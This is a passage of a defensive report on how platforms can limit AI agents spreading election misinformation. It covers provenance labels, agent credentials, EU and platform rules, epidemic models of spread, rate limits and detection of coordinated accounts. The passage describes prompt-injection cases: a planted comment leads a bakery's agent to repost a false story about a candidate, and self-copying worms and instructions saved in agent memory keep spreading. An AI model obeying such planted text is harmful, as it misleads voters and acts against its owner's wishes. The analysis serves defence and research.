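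A test for amplification would therefore be stricter than the trifecta, requiring supervision for any agent that both reads strangers' text and publishes to an audience. Dougherty's write-only agent would pass, and a logged-out browsing agent usually would too. The bakery's and newsletter's agents would need a person to check their posts, because their owners use them to read what strangers write and publish something in response.

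## Labelling posts and identifying agents

When the bakery's agent reposts the mayoral story, people in the town see an ordinary post from the bakery. They can't tell whether the owner, an employee or a program shared it. The agent's internal records of where text came from don't help them, because those records stay with the agent. They need provenance that they or the platform can check, such as a mark on the content, a signature from the software that posted it, or proof of who is behind the account.

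### Marks on the content

Content Credentials are signed records attached to a file. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera, editing program or AI image generator records how it made or changed the file, adds a cryptographic fingerprint of the content, and signs the record with its own key. A platform or a viewer's software can check the signature and detect later changes. But the record is lost if a platform strips metadata from uploads, and a screenshot doesn't include it.

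A watermark is part of the content itself. Google's SynthID slightly alters the pixels of images that Google's models generate, in a pattern that a detector can find. Google designed it to survive cropping and compression, so it often survives a screenshot too. For text, SynthID uses a secret key to favour some of the model's likely next words over others, and the detector checks whether a passage contains more of the favoured words than chance would produce. This pattern survives copying and retyping, but paraphrasing or translation weakens it. A twenty-word post contains too few words for a confident result.

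South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, consider watermarks and content records too unreliable to be the only means of holding agents accountable. These tools also mark content rather than the agent that posts it, and the bakery's agent only reposted an article. If a person wrote the article, there is no AI content to mark, and if the organiser generated it with an open model, he could leave the watermark out. A mark would be more useful on a fake video of the candidate, if the generator added one.

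### Signatures from the software

Automated programs have usually identified themselves to websites by a name that anyone can copy, or by an internet address that may belong to a rented server. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets a website check which company's software is contacting it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the September draft. The agent's provider keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key online. The agent signs each request and includes the public key's web address. The website, or a company that filters its traffic, then fetches the key and checks the signature.

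The signature covers at least the website's address and the location of the key. It does not have to cover the text of a post, although an agent can add a signed fingerprint of the text. If the signature covers only the minimum, someone who intercepts the request could reuse the signature on the same website until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

The signature is attached to the request, not to the published post, so readers learn nothing from it unless the platform records the result of checking it and displays a label. According to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent and Google is experimenting with signatures, while Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel can check them.

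### Proof of who stands behind an account

A valid Web Bot Auth signature could show that a request came from a particular company's agent, but not which of its customers the agent was working for. When a browsing agent uses its owner's login, its actions may appear to the website to be the owner's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends delegation, in which the agent presents a credential naming both the owner and itself.

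South and colleagues describe how to do this by extending the protocols that already let people log in to one service with an account from another. For the bakery, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The owner logs in to an identity provider, which signs a token identifying the owner.
2. The owner registers the agent there, and a second token identifies the agent.
3. The owner signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It can state what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how to revoke it.
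4. The agent presents these credentials to the social network, which checks them before accepting a post.

This ties the agent to an account but doesn't show that the account belongs to a unique human being. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues propose a credential for that purpose, which an issuer such as a government gives to each person only once. The holder can prove to a website that the credential is valid without revealing a name, and uses a different pseudonym on each site so that neither the sites nor the issuer can link the person's accounts. South and colleagues suggest combining the two systems, so that an agent authorised by a verified person could enter a space reserved for people.

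| Method | What it covers | Who makes it | Who checks it | After copying or a screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials | A file and its recorded history | The camera, editing program or AI generator | Platforms and viewers' software | An exact copy keeps the record, but a screenshot loses it |
| Watermark | Pixels or word choices (a pattern, not a signature) | The AI generator | Anyone with the detector | Often survives, though rewriting weakens it in text |
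| Web Bot Auth | A request to a website, often without the post's text | The agent's provider | The website or its traffic filter | Only a visible platform label remains |
| Delegation token | Permission for an agent to act | The owner | The platform | Only a visible platform label remains |
| Personhood credential | The holder's status as one real person | The issuer | The website | Only a visible platform label remains |

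### A hijacked post with valid credentials

Suppose the bakery has adopted all of these measures. Its agent signs every request and has a delegation token that permits replies and reposts, and its profile carries a label naming the bakery as the owner. A planted comment then makes the agent repost the mayoral story. The platform finds a valid signature, a permitted action and a correct label, because the bakery's agent did post from the bakery's account. These checks don't show whether the owner wanted the post. Meunier and Major likewise warn that a valid signature doesn't establish that an agent is benign or that its request is authorised.

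Token theft creates a similar problem. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the database flaw on Moltbook exposed about 1.5 million tokens, and anyone with a valid token could act as the agent it belonged to.

Narrower permissions would reduce the damage. The bakery's token could work like the list of permitted actions in Hossen's proposal and allow replies but not reposts. South and colleagues see such limits as a safety net for agents that someone has tricked.

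Payment systems offer a stricter model. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user signs an authorisation tied to the contents of a transaction. Other researchers have proposed making each authorisation usable only once. A social network could similarly require the owner's signature on the exact text and destination of every post. The signature would be much better evidence that the owner intended the post, though owners can sign things they haven't read. This requirement would also prevent agents from posting unsupervised.

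### What identification makes possible

A platform that knows who owns each agent can count owners instead of agents. Moltbook had far fewer owners than registered agents. If an organiser had to link fifty commenting agents to one verified identity, a platform could count them as one person. It would still count fifty hijacked agents as fifty people, because they belong to fifty real residents. Web Bot Auth alone can't support a count of owners, since Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individual people.

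Identification could help more directly by alerting owners. If a social network can tell the teacher's posts from her agent's, it can notify her as soon as the agent shares an article. She knows she only asked for a summary, so she can recognise the mistake better than any outside investigator, and she may be able to delete the post before many friends see it. South and colleagues' delegation tokens can include an address where services record what the agent did, so she could also check that record.

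She could then revoke the agent's token without changing her own password. Revoking access is more complicated when several people share an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent authorisation remains. If the bakery's owner withdrew permission but a manager had also granted it, the agent might continue to post.

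Web Bot Auth has no revocation system. A provider can remove a stolen key from its website, but other sites may accept the key until they refresh their stored copies. A platform could block everything one provider signs while that provider fixes a weakness. This would stop a planted comment from hijacking more copies of the product, but it would also block all the provider's other customers on that platform.

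Records of which agent posted what would also help investigators find a claim's first source. They could ask the owners of several agents for logs and look for a comment that all the agents had read. If the claim came from a relayed story, signed articles might help them trace it from the newsletter back to the three imitation news sites. However, a fake news site can validly sign its own articles, and investigators may lose the trail wherever somebody rewrites the story without naming a source.

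Agents that read posts could also use provenance, by giving less weight to unverified accounts. The platform would have to supply each account's status separately from its posts, because an organiser could otherwise write "verified resident" in a comment. Models may still make poor use of the information, since labelling pages as official barely reduced acceptance of a false claim in Yu and colleagues' simulation. It may work better to have a program exclude unverified accounts when it counts how many residents support a view, instead of leaving the model to decide how much weight to give them.

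### Whether labels change what people believe

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. In one experiment, the effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. An AI label might therefore slow the spread of the mayoral story, but it would also reduce trust in an accurate AI-written summary of the town auditor's report.

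Another experiment found no such effect on persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about its author. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved or how willing people were to share the argument.

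The results may differ because readers can judge an argument on its merits, but a headline gives them little to judge except its source. If so, labels might weaken a campaign of short accusations more than one that uses long arguments.

Neither experiment tested a label saying that a post on a friend's account was shared by an agent. Such a label could have a larger effect, because the teacher's followers might otherwise take the post as her own opinion. It could also have no effect if so many posts carried it that people stopped noticing it.

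### What platforms require

X's developer guidelines require automated accounts that use its programming interface to carry an "Automated" label on their profile, state who runs them and link to an account that a person manages. X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, make account holders responsible for what connected software does. AI bots that reply to people need X's written approval, and automated likes are banned. Since February, an automated reply has also been allowed only if the original author mentions or quotes the account, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

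With X's approval, the bakery's agent could answer customers who mention the bakery. It could also repost articles, since X permits automated reposts for information or entertainment if they aren't spam. X's rules would stop a planted comment from getting the agent to like a post, but not from getting it to share the mayoral story.

These rules don't permit the teacher's browsing agent, because X forbids software from operating its website and may permanently suspend accounts that break this rule. Companies nevertheless sell agents that work this way. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) advertises agents that "can use every app and website the same way you do". X won't apply an automated label to an agent it can't distinguish from its owner, and the owner could lose the account if X detects the automation.

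In October 2026, X began checking whether people are behind suspicious accounts. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that users must submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, and that X plans to let them wave a hand at the camera instead. The teacher would pass because she is a real person and the account is hers, but the check can't show whether she or her agent wrote an earlier post.

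Reddit introduced an "App" label for permitted automated accounts in March 2026. Biometric Update reports that the label covers apps built on Reddit's developer platform and other automated accounts that follow the rules. Reddit may ask an account to confirm that a person is behind it if, for instance, it posts unusually fast. Chief executive Steve Huffman named web agents as a possible trigger, Social Media Today reports. Verification methods include passkeys, Face ID and World ID, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026).

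Other platforms concentrate on whether AI made the content. Bell (2026) reports in *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account* that Instagram demotes AI-generated influencers whose accounts are not clearly labelled. Gupta (2026), in *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule*, describes a LinkedIn button for reporting suspected AI "slop" and a Snapchat rule that keeps fully AI-generated videos out of its recommendations. Neither measure is designed to catch an agent that shares an article written by a person.

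### What the law requires

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know when they are interacting with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this to social media bots and other agents that deal directly with people. Such agents should disclose that they are artificial and whom they act for. A watermark that only software can detect is not enough. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

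The law treats an agent's provider differently from its deployer, the person or firm using it. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no deployer duties, so the teacher would not have to label her agent's posts. The agent's provider must still design it to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with other people. The bakery uses its agent for business, so the personal exemption does not cover it.

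Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. Text is exempt if someone takes editorial responsibility for it and it has undergone human review or editorial control. The newsletter's unsupervised morning post about the candidate would probably need a label in the EU. If the owner reviewed the post before publishing it and took editorial responsibility for it, the false story could appear without a label.

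Providers also have a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on generated content. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), this duty applies from August 2026 for new systems and from December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market. The law firm Paul Weiss gives February 2, 2027 as the date for making watermark detection work across different systems. A voluntary code of practice suggests signed metadata and watermarks. According to another law firm, PLMJ, the code treats logs of a model's output as a supplement that suits text but is not sufficient alone. When Slaughter and May reviewed the code, the common technical requirements still had to be developed, except those for signed metadata.

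A platform that only carries other people's posts is not a deployer under the AI Act. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but the Act does not require it. Chinese rules that took effect in September 2025 require platforms to check uploads for such marks and label AI-generated content.

California took a narrower approach in 2018, passing a law against using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law fits an organiser who runs fake accounts better than it fits the bakery's owner, who did not intend to deceive anyone.

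### Objections to identifying agents and people

South and colleagues acknowledge that a central identity provider could track people across the web by logging and connecting their activity on different sites. They suggest verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that people can present directly while revealing only the necessary facts. A site could then learn that an agent has a verified owner without learning the owner's name. But developers would have to rebuild functions such as revocation, which existing login systems already handle well.

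People who criticise an employer or a government may need accounts that nobody can connect to their names. Huffman argues that Reddit users "shouldn't have to sacrifice" anonymity for transparency, and personhood credentials offer a way to combine the two. But people would still have to identify themselves to an issuer, and if a government were the only issuer, it could deny credentials to its critics. Having several issuers would reduce that power, but it would also make counts of independent voices less reliable, because one person could collect a credential from each issuer.

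Strict checks can also exclude people who have no identity documents or suitable phone, or who don't want to give a company a video of their face. Other people use agents because they can't easily use a website themselves. South and colleagues propose letting a verified person delegate access to an agent, which would help these users but not people who can't get verified. Reddit says its checks will be rare, which limits how many people they affect, but someone who can't pass one can still be excluded.

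The most common objection is that campaigns won't identify their own agents. Meunier and Major designed their protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise their software, and they accept that an agent can abandon one identity and create another. If most honest operators' agents signed their requests, a platform could treat unsigned automated traffic more strictly. It would still need another way to distinguish that traffic from ordinary people's requests, which are also unsigned. Campaign organisers could also pay real people to lend them verified accounts.

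This objection is weaker when an agent has been hijacked, because the agent usually belongs to an honest owner and may run on a well-known product. If that product labels every post its agents publish, the mayoral story will be labelled too. Software outside the model should add the label, because a planted instruction could make the model leave it out.

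## Rate limits, caps on reach and the detection of coordination

A label on the bakery's repost shows people that an agent shared the mayoral story, but other agents can still read the repost and share the story again. Even when every defence inside the bakery's agent has failed, platforms can slow that spread by limiting how often accounts post and how many readers each post gets, and by looking for groups of accounts that act together.

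### When a message keeps spreading

Wang and Saxena describe how a message spreads between agents using the reproduction number, R, a measure from epidemiology. R is the average number of further agents that pass on a message because one agent did. In their model, R = k × p, where k is the number of agents that read each message and p is the chance that a reader passes it on. If 100 agents read each post and each has a 2% chance of passing it on, R is 2.

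If each post leads to an average of R posts in the next round, one starting post leads to an average of R posts in the first round, R² in the second, and so on. When R is above 1, the number of posts per round grows until the message runs out of new readers. When R is below 1, the number shrinks, and the total, including the starting post, averages 1/(1 − R).

Suppose the platform responds by showing each post to no more than 40 agents.

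| | 100 readers per post | 40 readers per post |
|---|---|---|
| R, if p is 2% | 2 | 0.8 |
| Average posts in rounds 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 0.8, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41 |
| Average total from one starting post | Keeps growing | 5 |
| Average total from 100 starting posts | Keeps growing | 500 |
| Chance that one post's chain dies out | About 20% | 100% |

Even with 100 readers per post, a chain can die out early by chance. For that to happen, each reader must either ignore the message, with probability 1 − p, or pass it on and start a chain that also dies out, with probability p × q. The probability that the chain dies out, q, is therefore the smallest solution of q = (1 − p + pq)^k, which is about 20% here. If an organiser started five such chains, all five would die out only about once in 3,000 attempts.

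The cap stops the message from growing by itself, but the organiser can make up for this with more starting posts. A hundred seeding accounts still produce about 500 posts, roughly 400 of them from other people's agents, and that may be enough for a campaign aimed at a town.

Caps also need a margin for error, because the total number of posts rises steeply as R approaches 1. If the organiser finds slightly better wording and p rises from 2% to 2.4%, R becomes 0.96 and each starting post leads to an average of 25 posts instead of 5.

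### How far to trust the calculation

Wang and Saxena took their values for p, the chance that an agent passes on a message it reads, from the success rates of prompt injection tests. They treat these values as upper limits, since an agent may obey an instruction without passing it on. At their lowest rate, 10.7%, a message needs ten readers per post to cross the threshold for lasting growth. With 20 readers per post, a single starting post has an 85% chance of setting off that growth. If only one in five of the agents that obeyed also passed the message on, the threshold would rise to about 47 readers per post.

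Only the product of k and p matters, so a model that is ten times harder to hijack gives no extra protection if ten times as many agents read each post. Wang and Saxena point out that on a forum where every agent reads every post, even the most resistant model they compared would pass the threshold with more than about ten agents.

An average p can also understate the danger of some messages, since agents that run on the same model often fall for the same wording. If one wording in 50 works on every agent and the rest work on none, p still averages 2%. But with 40 readers per post, R is 40 for the wording that works, so the cap would barely slow its spread.

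A planted instruction also spreads from agent to agent only if each agent copies it. The comment on the bakery's page told agents to repost an article. The repost contains the article but not the comment, so an agent that reads the repost finds no instruction. To reach those agents, the comment would have to tell each agent to include the instruction in its own post, where people could see it. Wang and Saxena describe laboratory attacks that copy themselves this way, including one in which an email makes an AI assistant forward the same malicious text to others.

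The other uncertainty is how many readers are agents. If the teacher has 300 followers and 5% of them let agents read and post for them, k is 15. With p at 2%, R is 0.3, and her agent's post leads to an average of 0.4 further posts. On ordinary social networks, then, planted instructions are more likely to produce one wave of posts from a popular thread than a self-sustaining outbreak. Outbreaks are easier to imagine on a site like Moltbook, where all the readers are supposed to be agents.

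### Agents that pass on what they believe

The formula describes hijacked agents that forward the planted text. Wang and Saxena distinguish these from relaying agents, such as the newsletter's, which pass on a false story because they treat it as true.

The formula still roughly describes how a believed story spreads, with p as the chance that an agent finds it worth repeating. But p probably changes as the story travels. A story looks better supported when it appears in more places, whereas an instruction doesn't become more convincing because other agents have obeyed it. R could therefore start below 1 and rise above it after the organiser's fake accounts have posted enough copies. It could also fall once a reporter publishes a correction that agents can find.

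Defences that find and isolate hijacked agents don't help against this kind of spread, because the agents that pass on the story are working normally. Wang and Saxena conclude that the controls have to be on the channel itself. People can also carry the story between channels. If a resident copies the newsletter's summary into a neighbourhood forum, agents there will read it as a resident's post, with no sign that an agent wrote the summary.

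### Instructions that stay with an agent

Unlike the agents discussed so far, which post once, an agent that saves a planted instruction to its memory can keep posting until someone removes the instruction. It may then read the instruction again. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a standard epidemic model in which individuals recover but can catch the disease again.

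The model has two rates. The spread rate, β, is the number of agents that each affected agent would affect per day if all the others were unaffected. The recovery rate, γ, is the share of affected agents that owners clean up per day. If i is the share of agents affected, new cases arise at a rate of β × i × (1 − i), because only unaffected agents can become new cases. Recoveries occur at a rate of γ × i. New cases and recoveries balance when i = 1 − γ/β. If γ is larger than β, the instruction disappears.

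For example, if β is 0.2 and owners clean up 5% of affected agents a day, 75% of agents remain affected in the long run. Doubling the clean-up rate to 10% reduces this to 50%. Eliminating the instruction requires a rate of 20%. Halving the number of readers per message halves β, which reduces the final share as much as doubling the clean-up rate does.

The model assumes that any agent can reach any other and that cleaned-up agents are as vulnerable as before. If the developer's update makes them immune to that wording, the outbreak ends instead of settling at a steady level. The model suits an agent with a lasting bad instruction much better than it suits the bakery's agent, which reposted one article and went back to answering customers.

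### Four things a platform can limit

| Limit | Effect on a campaign | How an organiser could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per account | Fewer copies from each account | Use more accounts |
| Accounts per owner | Fewer starting posts | Buy or hijack accounts that belong to different people |
| Votes | Less help from the ranking system, and so fewer readers | Spread votes over many accounts, or plant instructions to vote |
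| Readers per message | A lower k | Publish more messages, or reply in threads that already have an audience |

Moltbook shows why a platform needs a rate limit and why that isn't enough. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the site at first had no rate limit to stop one person from posting thousands of times a minute. On January 31, 2026, the two linked spam accounts identified in *When Agents Talk* flooded the site with the slogan "Karma for Karma". The flood began with a single test post at 04:24, continued with 199 posts in one minute that afternoon, and peaked 17 minutes later at 4,999 posts in a minute.

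Moltbook later limited agents to one post every two hours on their first day and one every 30 minutes after that. Even at the faster rate, 48 posts a day, a single account would need more than three months to publish what the spammer published in that minute. The site also suspended accounts for posting the same text twice, for 24 hours for the first offense and a week for each later offense.

Zenity Labs got around both rules in its harmless campaign by varying its posts and spreading them over several accounts, each more than a day old. If a post stays visible in the list of new posts for five to ten minutes, three to six such accounts taking turns could keep one of an organiser's posts in view all day.

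Posting limits raise the number of accounts a campaign needs, which is useful if accounts are hard to get, but on Moltbook they were easy to get. A limit on accounts per owner would prevent an owner from getting around posting limits with extra accounts only if the platform could identify owners, and the proofs of ownership needed for this are not yet widely used.

Limits on how often an account can post and how many accounts an owner can have do little against hijacking. If fifty residents' agents each share the mayoral story once, every account is far below any reasonable posting limit and every owner has one account. Only a cap on readers affects those posts, and the platform has to apply it to the story or link as a whole, because a separate cap on each post would still allow the story fifty audiences.

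A cap on how many readers a post can reach is also the hardest limit to apply fairly. The platform may not know which readers are agents, since a browsing agent looks like its owner, and capping all readers would slow news that people want to see. The cap is easier to apply where agents collect posts through a programming interface, because the platform can choose which posts to send them without changing what people see.

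### WhatsApp's limit on forwarding

Messaging apps have tried something close to a cap on reach for human users. After false rumours spread during elections in Brazil and India, WhatsApp cut the number of chats to which a user could forward a message at once from 20 to five. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) estimated the effect using messages collected from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. It mapped which groups shared members and simulated how a false message would spread through these networks under different forwarding limits.

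Lowering the number of chats a user could send a message to at once from the original 256 to five slowed the spread by a factor of ten to a hundred, but a highly viral message still reached the whole network. In one simulation of the Indian groups, based on the real intervals between posts, 60% of users had seen the message within 200 minutes, even with the limit of five. In Indonesia, it took more than two weeks before the message had won over 80% of users.

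The formula for R helps explain why the limit was too weak to stop such messages. A WhatsApp group could have 256 members at the time, so a message forwarded to five full groups could reach 1,280 people. With that many readers, R is above 1 whenever p is more than about 0.08%. The true threshold is higher because real groups overlap and many aren't full, but five forwards could still reach far more than five people.

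A delay can still be valuable, because about 80% of the images in the study circulated for no more than two days. If a false story about a candidate appears two days before the vote, slowing it tenfold may do nearly as much good as stopping it.

The study covers only public groups, and it simulates the effect of the limit instead of comparing real behaviour before and after the limit was introduced. Forwarding a message to a sixth chat takes a person extra effort, but an agent can paste the text into every chat as a new message, which a limit on forwarding wouldn't cover.

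De Freitas Melo and colleagues suggest adding a quarantine, in which WhatsApp would temporarily restrict forwarding for suspicious messages and users, especially during elections. In their simulations, many people saw a message before more than a few had passed it on, and restricting forwarding during that period would have prevented most of the later spread.

### Emergency brakes

A platform could also pause a post only when it starts to spread unusually fast. Stock exchanges pause trading when prices move unusually fast, and Wang and Saxena tested similar brakes in a simulated market. They first measured how three language models responded to a fake headline about an investigation into a company. All three usually sold the whole position. They then simulated hundreds of agents trading on those measured decisions. The agents sold because they treated the headline as true, not because anyone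 had hijacked them.

With 200 agents using the decisions measured for DeepSeek's model, the headline caused a crash in 93% of runs when it reached all of them and in none when it reached only half. With 400 agents, it caused a crash in every run, even when it reached only half of them, or about 200 agents. The crashes depended on the number of agents that saw the headline, not the percentage. A social platform that limits a suspicious post to half of its usual audience may likewise achieve little if that half is still large.

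When each agent acted on its own schedule, waiting one to ten minutes between decisions, the crash rate with 400 agents fell from 100% to 13%. With 600 agents, it was 97%. On a social platform, staggering when agents check their feeds could give people time to correct a story before most agents have read it, though this helps only if someone issues a correction.

The most effective safeguard was a simple rule, outside the language model, that froze new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall in price. It reduced the average fall after the fake headline from about 9.6% to 1.1%. It also mistakenly halted trading in quiet conditions, on average 0.6 times an hour for 400 DeepSeek agents. A less sensitive setting reduced this to 0.2 times an hour.

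The trading pause that US exchanges use did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. It compares the current price with the average over the previous five minutes, and because the agents sold over about four minutes, the average fell along with the price. A platform that compares how fast a story is spreading now with how fast it spread over the last few minutes could miss a campaign that builds up gradually for the same reason.

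The comparison with markets is limited because other traders in the simulation brought the price back to its true value within minutes, while nothing similar corrects a false accusation.

### Simulated campaigns and countermeasures

*Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* (Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues, May 2026) helps to show which limits would hurt a campaign most. It compares three campaign tactics in a network of 1,000 artificial users, with the campaign controlling between 0% and 45% of the accounts, and leaves the testing of defences to later work.

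| Tactic | What the campaign accounts did | Share of other users who saw campaign content |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a new narrative | Posted and replied with the campaign's own story | Low and variable with few accounts; over 80% with 30% of accounts |
| Supporting an existing narrative | Boosted and added to a view already common on the network | Usually over 80%, even with few accounts |
| Countering an existing narrative | Replied to posts that expressed a common view | Over 90% in four of five runs with 4% of accounts |

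A limit on the number of accounts would do the most damage to the first tactic. Forty accounts were enough for the third tactic, replying in existing threads, because each reply reached people who were already reading the thread. A cap on reach would therefore have to cover replies as well as posts. The reply tactic also changed the simulated users' stated beliefs the most, whereas supporting a popular view reached many users but changed their stated beliefs only slightly.

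Each tactic used a different topic, so the topics may explain part of the difference. The simulation also had no moderation or recommendation system, and users saw posts only from accounts they followed. It therefore can't show how a real platform's ranking would treat the replies.

Two studies from the following month did test countermeasures, also in simulations. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) compared four ways of slowing hateful posts. Warning labels increased the spread of hateful posts, possibly because readers took posts without a label to be more acceptable. Acting against the accounts that amplified the posts most in densely connected networks best balanced reducing hateful posts with sparing harmless ones. If an agent has been hijacked, such an amplifier could be a well-followed account whose owner has done nothing wrong.

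*Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Shirzadi, 2026) simulates attackers who try to push a network's opinions further apart. It separately tests two defenses, assigning some users to argue against the manipulation and making users in general more resistant to it. Both reduced the effect, but neither generally returned the network to its state before the attack.

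### Signs that accounts act together

Limits on single accounts or posts miss campaigns that spread their activity across many of them, so platforms also look for patterns across accounts. The usual signs are timing, wording and names, and researchers have searched for all three on Moltbook.

Zhang and colleagues found at least one such sign in 3,734 agents, or 13.7% of those in their Moltbook sample. They found 301 groups of similar names, the largest with 141 numbered variants of one name. One identical message about creating a cryptocurrency token appeared 2,411 times under 136 names, or about 18 posts per name. A limit of 48 posts a day would hardly have affected this activity, but a search for duplicate text would find it at once.

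The researchers measured how much two agents' periods of activity overlapped. If two agents were active together in eight periods, and at least one was active in twelve, the overlap is 8/12, or 67%. They found 160 pairs with an overlap above 50%, including one at 95.3%.

Li studied four accounts that wrote about 32% of all comments in the site's first days and posted almost all of theirs on February 5. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. But their wording was more varied than ordinary commenters', so a search for duplicate comments might have missed them. Their share of comments fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened, but new accounts partly replaced them. One wrote 8,337 comments in about ten hours.

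*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) uses a general timing rule to identify coordination. It counts an episode whenever a minimum number of agents act on the same post within a few minutes of each other, soon after the post appears. More than 98% of these episodes lasted less than a day, so a platform that reviews suspicious activity once a week would usually be too late to interrupt them.

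Posts with an episode of coordination received about six times as much early engagement as similar posts without one, and appeared more than three times as often in the researchers' snapshots of Moltbook's feeds. These figures don't show how much coordination helped, because agents may have rushed to posts that were going to be popular anyway. Part of the difference in engagement also follows from the definition, since a post counts as coordinated only if several agents have already engaged with it.

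### Whether independent agents look coordinated

On Moltbook, ordinary behaviour can easily resemble a campaign. Zhang and colleagues found that the median post received its first comment after 16 seconds, and 90.3% of posts received one within a minute. If a post is visible for only five to ten minutes, it will receive most of its reactions in that time, whether or not the agents reacting to it are connected.

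Fixed schedules can also make unrelated agents look coordinated. Many agents wake at regular intervals, and Li used this regularity to distinguish agents that run by themselves from those that people direct. But two unrelated agents that wake every half hour, day and night, are both active in every hour, so their activity overlaps completely when measured by the hour. Overlap is better evidence of coordination between agents that are active only occasionally, because they are unlikely to be active at the same times repeatedly by chance.

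Agents can use the same wording because they were given the same instructions. In Moltbook's first days, 17.2% of posts contained the phrase "my human", which agents used to refer to their owners. Li traced the phrase to the platform's own skill file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. An investigator who didn't know about the file might have mistaken thousands of unconnected agents for a single campaign. Agents that run on the same model and summarise the same article are also likely to choose similar words.

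Nobody knows how often these methods wrongly flag independent agents as coordinated. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that nobody has confirmed the labels in their data, and that fan communities and other groups with a common interest can also look coordinated. They add that detectors can seem more accurate than they are when researchers train and test them on the same period and communities, because campaigns and platforms change.

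Hijacked agents are hard to detect with these methods. The fifty residents have unrelated names and years of unrelated posts, and each agent may introduce the mayoral story in its own words. But the agents all shared the same link just after reading the same thread. A platform that hosts both the thread and the posts could look for this pattern, since it can usually see which logged-in accounts opened the thread. If the agents read the planted comment on one platform and post on another, neither platform has records of both the reading and the posting.

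### What false alarms cost

Suppose a town has 20,000 accounts and a campaign hijacks 50 of them. A detector that catches 90% of hijacked accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 45 hijacked accounts and about 200 innocent ones. If the platform suspended every flagged account in the last days before the vote, it would silence more residents than had their accounts hijacked. The owners of the 45 hijacked accounts would also be suspended, even though they are victims.

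False alarms would also be most likely at bad moments, such as during a factory fire, when hundreds of residents and their agents might share the same safety notice within minutes. An organiser could also cause false alarms on purpose, for instance by having fake accounts copy the slogan of a candidate's real supporters until the detector treated the supporters as part of an influence campaign.

The harm from a mistake depends on what the platform does next. An automatic suspension needs strong evidence, such as thousands of identical posts under numbered names. Weaker evidence may be enough to stop recommending a link for an hour while someone checks it, or to ask the owners whether they meant to share it. The teacher can answer in seconds, and if fifty owners say no, the platform learns more than it could from the timing of the posts.
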